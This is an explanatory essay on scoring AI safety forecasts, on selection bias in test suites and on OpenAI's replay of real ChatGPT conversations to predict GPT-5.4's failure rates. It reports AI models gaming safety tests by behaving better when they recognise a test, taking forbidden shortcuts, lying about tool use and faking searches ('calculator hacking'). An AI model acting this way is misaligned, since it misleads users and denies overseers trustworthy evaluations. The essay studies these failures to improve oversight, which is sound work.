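In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 American districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) puts the results into one table.

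| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert later pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley did have some skill. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of them would have come true. In fact, 28 did. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't show this skill because nearly all the correct forecasts were for quiet periods that anyone could have predicted.

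Other scores show that Finley had some skill, but they range from 14% to 52%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he had raised a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 52%. Gilbert's own measure, which removes the hits expected by luck, gives 22%, and one by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle gives 14%. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, reports a 36% improvement over chance on a later measure. None of these scores is a mistake, but a forecaster who could pick one after seeing the table could choose the highest, which is one more reason to register the score in advance.

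AI failures are often rarer than tornadoes. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, the monitor flagged Sol only 0.135% of the time. If it caught every failure and raised no false alarms, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 99.9% of the time. High accuracy therefore means little without a simple baseline for comparison. For a new model, the obvious baseline is the previous model's failure rate, which can be hard to beat. The GPT-5.4 forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, did not beat it on average.

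Finley also had trouble grading his forecasts. He relied on more than 800 reporting stations and admitted that they couldn't cover all 18 districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Scores that reward honesty

Finley forecast only yes or no, but forecasts given as probabilities need a different kind of score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

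Suppose a safety researcher believes there is a 20% chance that a red team will break a model within a week, and announces a probability *p*. The Brier score is the squared gap between *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the team breaks the model and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the researcher gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both. The researcher's expected Brier score is

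0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*² = (*p* − 0.2)² + 0.16

This is smallest when *p* is 20%, the researcher's true belief. The table gives the expected penalty for four possible announcements. Its last column uses the unsquared gap between *p* and the outcome.

| Announced probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.23 |
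| 20% (true belief) | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The plain gap is improper, though it looks as reasonable as the other two. The researcher scores best under it by announcing that a break is impossible. Forecasters call this hedging, which means announcing something other than what one believes to get a better score, even if the announcement sounds more certain than the belief.

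The choice between the two proper scores also matters for rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases and its developer forecasts one in 10,000, the developer's expected Brier score is only 0.08% worse than an honest forecaster's, but its expected logarithmic score is 18% worse. However, under the logarithmic score, a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty after a single failure. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to each count, which turns no failures in 500 cases into a forecast of 0.1%.

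Forecasters sometimes have good reason to exaggerate a danger. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed warning can have such serious consequences that forecasters may be justified in warning too often. It would be cleaner for the forecaster to report a 5% chance of fog and for the airport to decide that 5% is enough to act on. A developer can do the same by publishing its honest estimate of the danger and setting a cautious threshold for release.

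### The forecaster's dilemma

A proper score stops working if someone chooses the occasions by their outcomes. The public tends to do this, because it looks at forecasts mainly after disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis and describes the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 over the lack of a warning, and a higher court acquitted them in 2015.

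Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 partly predictable outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another always forecast the average. A third, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to the best possible forecast, which is a huge exaggeration.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
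|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist did best on the extreme outcomes even though it was by far the worst forecaster overall. When outcomes were easier to predict, the best possible forecaster did best on the extremes as well as overall. The problem is therefore most serious where forecasting is hard, as it probably is for AI incidents.

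The researcher who expects a break with 20% probability faces the same incentive. If the evaluator counts a break ten times as heavily as a quiet week, the expected Brier score becomes 10 × 0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*², and the announcement that minimizes it rises from 20% to 71%. If the evaluator looks only at weeks with a break, the best announcement is 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that the exaggeration goes unpenalized when the disaster doesn't happen, because nobody then checks the forecast. The opposite selection is just as bad, because a developer that cites only its uneventful releases makes "nothing will go wrong" look like a perfect forecast.

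The simplest remedy is to score every forecast. Choosing cases by what people knew beforehand is also safe. For example, an evaluator could take all of a forecaster's 20% forecasts and check whether the event happened about a fifth of the time. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, adds that anyone comparing forecasters has to apply the same condition to all of them.

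An evaluator who cares mostly about extremes can use a weighted score that is still proper. It is based on the probability each forecaster gave to extreme outcomes on every occasion, including those when none occurred. Under one such score, the extremist came last again, with a penalty of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best possible forecaster. But Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary logarithmic score was often at least as good at telling better forecasters from worse ones.

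### Tests built from past failures

AI developers choose cases by outcome whenever they build a test from prompts that an earlier model failed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts, purely at random. The developer runs it once, and it fails about 100 of them. The developer keeps those 100 as a test of "challenging prompts" and runs an identical copy of the model on them. The copy fails about 10. The failure rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed.

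Running the old model again on the same 100 prompts removes the illusion, because the old model will also fail about 10. The developer has to discard the first run, which it used to choose the prompts, and compare the two models only on new runs.

In practice, some failures are persistent and others are due to chance. Suppose the old model always fails 40 of the 1,000 prompts, has a 10% chance of failing each of another 600, and never fails the rest. The first run again produces about 100 failures, of which 40 are persistent and 60 are due to chance. On a second run of those 100 prompts, the old model fails about 40 + 6 = 46. If a new model fixes half of the persistent failures and changes nothing else, it fails about 26. That is a 74% improvement over the old model's first run but a 43% improvement over its second.

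*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Cacioli ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on two versions of a small Llama model, and the newer version scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall. The analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining questions, the older version got 454 right at most twice in ten tries. The newer version did better on 163 of these by more than noise would explain, and worse on none. The older version got another 187 right at least eight times, and the newer version did worse on 105 of these and better on none. A developer could therefore use the first group to report a large gain, and a critic could use the second to report a large loss. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model's score can only fall on a question it always got right.

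Rerunning the old model does not solve the whole problem, because a test built from one model's persistent failures still favours other models, as OpenAI's saved jailbreaks do. For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote reading-comprehension questions to defeat a particular model, and the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong, so its score was 0%. They then retrained the same kind of model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The retrained models scored between 10.7% and 19.7%.

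Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran into this when training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short programs print. The exam consisted of 889 programs that the original model had got wrong four times out of four. When Schröder ran the original model again as a control, it got 12 right. After one round of training, four versions of the model got between 92 and 131 right. Schröder attributes this gain largely to how the exam was selected. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the model's answers, the same round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, though later rounds produced a real improvement, to 16.7%.

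The best solution is a fresh set of cases chosen without looking at either model's answers. If the developer wants only hard cases, it can run both models once, keep every prompt that either failed, and run both again on those prompts, so that the selection gives neither model an advantage.

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, and it shows the latest versions of earlier models alongside Astra. Including those models is a good guard against mistaking luck for improvement, but it doesn't remove the advantage a new model gets from a test built on its predecessors' persistent failures. If the failures came from models older than Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra may still be fair.

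The forbidden-shortcut test also started from a past failure, but OpenAI ran Sol on newly built cases, so Sol's 48% isn't the result of picking cases where a model had failed by chance.

### Safety claims as forecasts

A claim like "the model rarely helps with harmful requests" is a kind of forecast, but nobody can score it unless the developer publishes five things.

| What to publish | Example | What the developer could do without it |
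|---|---|---|
| The event | A named grader, with fixed instructions, marks an answer as helping someone build a weapon | Change what counts as a failure |
| The probability or rate | 20 per million messages | Say that any result fits "rarely" |
| The population | All English messages in the consumer app, with production safeguards on | Point to a group of users with fewer failures |
| The dates | Published the day before release, for the second and third weeks after it | Write the forecast afterwards, or wait for a good week |
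| Every forecast made | A numbered list, including the ones that turned out wrong | Publish only the successes |

Registering forecasts, as researchers do with clinical trials, can establish when each one was made and what the full list was. Williams and colleagues did much of this for GPT-5.4, although they revised their forecasts after its release but before looking at the results.

Once the results are in, anyone can compute the score. If graders find *K* failures in *N* messages, the logarithmic score for a forecast rate *p* is

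−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the developer forecasts 20 failures per million messages, the previous model's rate was 40, and graders find 25 failures in a random sample of a million messages. The developer's forecast scores better than the old rate by about 2.7, which means that 25 failures were about 14 times as likely under the forecast as under the old rate. If graders had found 29 or more failures, the old rate would have scored better.

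A developer that sees a forecast of bad results may add safeguards, which makes the forecast look wrong even though it was useful. The developer should therefore state which safeguards the forecast assumes and issue a new one if they change. A developer may also cancel a release because of a forecast, which leaves no result to score. Leaving out these cases distorts the record less than choosing cases by outcome would, because the developer decided to cancel before anyone could know the outcome.

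Scoring works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose one developer estimates a one in 100 chance that a release causes a catastrophe, and another estimates one in 10,000. If nothing happens, the second developer's score is better by only 0.01. It would take about 300 uneventful releases, each with the same two forecasts, before the record favoured the second developer by 20 to one. Developers can get evidence sooner by also forecasting milder events that might precede a catastrophe, such as an agent attacking a system outside its task. But a good record on those events is only indirect evidence about the catastrophe.

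## Random samples of real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made their forecasts by taking people's past conversations with ChatGPT and having an unreleased model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations

The method starts with recent conversations between users and a released model. The researchers select user messages at random, with every eligible message equally likely to be chosen. For each selected message, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in an environment meant to match the real product.

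Suppose someone asked ChatGPT three questions about a tax form, and the second is randomly selected. The new model receives the first question, the old model's answer to it and the second question, then answers the second question without receiving the third.

An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their categories. They then settle on a grader for each category, which in this study is GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed set of instructions. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

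OpenAI's system cards usually rely on "Challenging Prompts", the suite built from past failures. Models fail these prompts far more often than they fail in real use. For example, GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts on graphic violence, about 1,200 times its rate in real conversations (13.7 per 100,000 replies).

To compare the two methods fairly, Williams and colleagues converted the prompt scores into forecasts. For each category they took three earlier models and fitted a line

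log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the prompts and *q* is its failure rate in real use. They then put in GPT-5.4's prompt score and read off a forecast. Three points are very few for a line, and the conversion can go badly wrong when a model passes every prompt. GPT-5.4 passed all the prompts on non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4.

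### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were with its three predecessors. Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The table shows the three most accurate and three least accurate forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

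| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, because the simulation showed in advance that the rate would triple. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across three releases was a factor of 1.5, but that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

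The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming the previous model's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap beyond chance has to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. With a perfect one, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated replies through different software from the product's. They say they have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix worked.

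### How good the evidence is

Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method predicted the direction of change. Nine categories had Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Some details make the gap less decisive. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the suite couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the prompts got 7. Two of the three releases had also already happened when the researchers made the comparison. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method got the direction right in seven of the nine categories. Of the four large changes, the simulation got all four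 right and the prompts got two.

The researchers had registered three hypotheses. Two were that the simulation's forecasts would score better than those from Challenging Prompts, and better than the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. Both comparisons used the logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities.

They tested both hypotheses by flipping the signs of the differences between scores. If two methods are equally good, the difference in any category is as likely to favour one as the other. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs. In 24 of these, the average difference favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047. This supports the hypothesis about Challenging Prompts at the usual 5% level. The test did not support the hypothesis about the previous model's rate (*p* = 0.66).

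But these are the third set of results.

| Version of the forecasts | *p* against Challenging Prompts | *p* against the previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on March 6, 2026, before release | 0.135 | 0.64 |
| Updated on April 20, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Corrected after the team had seen the outcomes | 0.047 | 0.66 |

After the April update made the simulation more realistic, the team found two mistakes in its inputs. One had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and the other gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting both mistakes made the team's own method look worse. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory. The forecasts they made entirely before release did not reach statistical significance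 at the 5% level. Readers can see this only because the team registered each version and published all three results.

The researchers say the simulation failed to beat a forecast of no change from the previous model partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's. The simulation beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But choosing categories by how much their rates changed favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11. Nobody knows before release which categories these will be.

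The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The main evidence for this assumption is that the auditor later found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, a behaviour that was unusually common in that model.

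### Why a recognisable test gives a biased answer

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure whether a model can tell a simulation from real use. They also compared simulations and real use with traditional tests, including coding benchmarks, maths problems and scenarios meant to elicit deception.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Simulation | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
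| The model's reasoning says that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The second copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

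A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a model fails at rate *f*ₜ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate *f*ᵣ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *a* of the cases in a suite as tests, and mistakes a share *b* of real conversations for tests, then the suite's failure rate differs from the real one by

(*a* − *b*) × (*f*ₜ − *f*ᵣ)

For example, suppose *a* is 99%, *b* is 5%, and the model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. The suite will show a failure rate of about 1.0%, while the real rate is 4.8%. Adding a million more cases of the same kind would make the 1.0% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

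The bias disappears if the model behaves the same way in both situations, or if *a* equals *b*. Random conversations from real use keep *a* close to *b* automatically. Choosing cases tends to push them apart, because a designer who wants a clear verdict will write a tidy scenario with an obvious temptation, which real users seldom produce. The average can still hide a problem. If a model is suspicious of only 5% of real conversations, but these include most of the dangerous requests, a simulation will provide little evidence of how it treats such requests when it isn't suspicious.

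### Awareness in the newest models

Models often behave better when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, a released model, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, adding the sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and these figures come from one environment.

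OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where the models met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results strongly, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

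So *f*ₜ depends on what the model believes is being tested. A model that believes it is being tested for persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness of being tested by adding a fixed amount to every failure rate.

Awareness is also becoming more common. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures count only awareness the model puts into words, and the newsletter Transformer notes that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate may be higher. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within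 a few months.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internals as well as its words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, its pipeline classified awareness as having shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no information on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has published something like *a* in the formula, but not *f*ₜ − *f*ᵣ.

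### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model needs only the text. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as opening files or sending network requests, and the files and websites will have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the tools' responses.

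They gave this simulator four aids: the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge one real and one simulated ending to the same task. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

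A later replay was less convincing. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with Astra, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of older models, so part of the increase from 0.76% may come from Astra itself.

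The replay was meant to compare the two models. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that voiced suspicion explains Astra's advantage, though Astra could have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

### What the developer still chooses

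A random sample is random only within the pool someone has defined. For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API (OpenAI's interface for software developers). They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

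Most of these exclusions have good privacy or engineering reasons, but they may remove much of the riskiest use. Someone planning a crime is probably more likely to choose a temporary chat, and agents can do more damage in Codex than a chatbot can in conversation. Suppose the eligible traffic is 70% of the total and has 10 failures per 100,000 replies, while the other 30% has 100. The overall rate is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 per 100,000, almost four times the rate in the sample.

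The choice of weeks also affects the results. Williams and colleagues found that the median category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt and other changes probably caused some of this variation. Still, a developer could make a new model look better than an equally safe predecessor by picking two weeks with few problems. The researchers used traffic from a long period and now think using the most recent traffic might have been better.

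The developer also writes the categories. None of the 20 is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, two of the areas in which OpenAI rates its models High or Critical. The auditor that looks for new problems could partly fill gaps in the list, but in this study it looked only for new kinds of misalignment.

Finally, the developer supplies the grader, and small errors matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful. A grader that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 will flag about 19. Checking the forecast after release won't expose such errors, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half the failures, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, so the forecast will look accurate. Someone has to check the grader separately, for example by having people read a random sample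 of flagged and unflagged replies.

### WildChat, a public substitute

Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's traffic, but they can use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to have their chats published without identifying details.

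There were good reasons to expect this to fail. People who know that their chats will become public may avoid sensitive subjects, and the conversations are two to three years old. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The forecasts were rough but informative. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, for behaviours whose rates differed by up to 10,000 times. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in its new replies at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations contained nothing like it.

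Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate, they were right 63.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these predictions are too weak to settle a close comparison.

WildChat works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories as closest to agentic work, such as misreporting a finished task or lying about tools. Errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, including these six, unless they calculated the two averages differently and a few enormous misses dominate the larger figure. The agentic categories also did significantly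 worse on a second measure designed for rare events, so the weakness is probably real, even if its size is unclear.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader see whether the model knew it was saying something false. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for cases where the model hid its uncertainty.

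WildChat is public, so researchers can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its prompts on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses it judged misaligned. Petri, the automated auditor, had already scored 11 of these models on invented scenarios about high-stakes misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

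The agreement between the two methods is surprising, since one uses ordinary chats and the other looks for deception and sabotage. A model's everyday behaviour may be a good guide to how it acts when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer the more cautious explanation that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor refusals or made-up facts. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right.

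They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with the older o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### What a random sample misses

Even a very large random sample can miss a rare disaster. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure half as common as that would still happen 250 times a day on a service that handled 100 million messages a day.

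Misuse also depends on what a model can do. Someone who asked an older model for help with an attack and got a useless answer probably gave up, so the old traffic contains only one clumsy request from them. If a new model can help, the same person may come back every day and bring others. Replaying the old request would show that the new model gives dangerous help, but the forecast would greatly understate how often people ask for it.

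Samples of past conversations also miss harmless new uses. If a company connects its chatbot to people's email or bank accounts, no earlier conversation contains those tools. Williams and colleagues say their results come from fairly similar models and don't show that the method works after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

Replays can also miss harms that build up slowly, because the new model writes only one reply and the grader judges only that reply. Suppose a model gradually encourages a lonely user to drop their friends over 50 messages. Each reply might look acceptable even if the whole conversation would not. In the replay, the older model has written all the earlier answers, so the new model hasn't shaped the conversation.

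The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. OpenAI has a separate test for long conversations, in which a simulated user responds to the model and the grader checks every reply. This is a stress test, because the company designed those conversations to be difficult.

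### Drawing more from the risky part

An evaluator can find more rare failures without giving up an unbiased rate. The trick is to sort the traffic into groups, called strata, draw more heavily from the risky ones, and then weight each group by its true share of the traffic. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of all conversations, and graders find *k*ₕ failures among the *n*ₕ conversations drawn from it, the estimated overall rate is

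Σ *W*ₕ × (*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 0.5% of those and in one in 100,000 of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 6 per 100,000. The standard error of the estimate is

√(Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ)

where *p*ₕ is the failure rate in each stratum. The table compares three ways to draw 100,000 conversations.

| Draw | From the risky 1% | Failures found, on average | Standard error, per 100,000 |
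|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Half from each stratum | 50,000 | 250 | 1.4 |
| Best split | 18,400 | 93 | 1.2 |

The best split makes each *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). This split halves the standard error. Halving the error without it would take four times as many conversations. It also gives the developer 93 failures to study instead of six. The half-and-half draw finds more failures but estimates the failure rate slightly less precisely than the best split, because it takes too few of the ordinary conversations that make up 99% of the traffic.

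The weights are essential. Anyone who simply divided the 250 failures by 100,000 would report a rate about 40 times too high.

The gain can be much larger for catastrophes. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations, and always within a recognisable group that makes up one in 10,000 conversations. Within that group it happens once in 1,000. By the rule of three, sampling about 3,000 conversations from the group would give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, compared with about 30 million from all traffic.

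The estimate can be right on average even if the classifier is inaccurate. If the classifier puts some dangerous conversations in the ordinary stratum, the sample from that stratum can still include them, though the estimate becomes less precise. But if the developer samples nothing from the ordinary stratum, the estimate leaves out every failure there. The developer should therefore fix the strata, weights and draws before seeing any results.

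Williams and colleagues mention this kind of sampling only as a possible improvement and haven't reported using it. Sampling also can't find a failure that no past conversation would trigger, so a developer still needs red teams.

### Privacy and an outside draw

OpenAI automatically removed account details and other identifying information before using the conversations, and it published only totals. These precautions are reasonable for use inside the company, but giving the same conversations to outsiders would be risky, because a person who describes their job, town and illness may be recognisable without a name.

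An outsider can still draw the sample while the conversations stay with the developer. The developer would first make a numbered list of every conversation in a period, marking any it wants to exclude and giving the reason for each. It would publish a hash of the list, along with the totals for each product. A later public lottery would determine which conversations to replay.

The new model would write its replies on the developer's computers, where the evaluator could run its own grader alongside the developer's. Only the counts would leave the company. An embedded evaluator bound by confidentiality could read a few hundred replies to see how often each grader was wrong. The developer would no longer control the random draw or the grading, and readers could at least see how much traffic the developer had excluded.

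The developer could still leave awkward conversations off the list. The evaluator could check for this by holding some conversations through ordinary user accounts and later looking for them on the list. As with PeerBench's spot checks, about 60 would probably be enough to detect this if 5% of all conversations were missing at random. A dishonest developer would more likely omit particular kinds of conversation, so the evaluator's test conversations would have to include the kinds the developer would most want to hide.

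Consent is harder to solve, because people who refuse to let a company use their chats have a good claim to be left out of evaluations too, and business customers may have contracts that forbid this use. An evaluator could ask a random sample of users to donate conversations, but those who agree will differ from those who don't. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public, consented datasets against their private traffic, which would show outsiders how much the two differ. The best dataset to collect next would contain long agent tasks with tools, because that is where WildChat fails.

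## How each method stands up to each kind of selective reporting

Every method of choosing test cases blocks some ways of biasing a report and leaves others open. For example, a developer could let a public lottery pick 100,000 conversations and report those results honestly, but omit a suite of hacking tests that went badly.

The developer can drop cases that the model fails, or a whole suite. It can try many runs or model versions and report only the best. It can tune the model to the test, or keep its scores low by giving it poor tools or little time. After seeing the scores, it can change the grader or the pass mark. It can also withhold a finding, including one that an outsider made.

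In the table, "stopped" means the developer can't use that kind of selective reporting or gains nothing by it. "Visible" means the developer can use it, but someone outside the company could notice. The marks apply to each method used alone and done well, meaning the plan predates the results and the developer doesn't control the random draw. The table has no column for a developer that picks its own cases with no other check, because that developer can use all seven kinds.

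| Way to bias the report | Outside experts | Red team | Sealed set | Registered plan | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping cases | Stopped | Untouched | Stopped | Visible | Stopped |
| Dropping suites | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Visible | Untouched |
| Picking the best run or version | Visible | Untouched | Stopped | Untouched | Visible |
| Tuning to the test | Untouched | Stopped | Stopped | Untouched | Stopped |
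| Weak elicitation | Visible | Untouched | Untouched | Visible | Stopped |
| Changing the grader or pass mark | Visible | Untouched | Visible | Visible | Untouched |
| Withholding results | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Visible | Untouched |

Only a registered plan does anything about dropped suites and withheld results, and even a plan doesn't stop them.

### The less obvious cells

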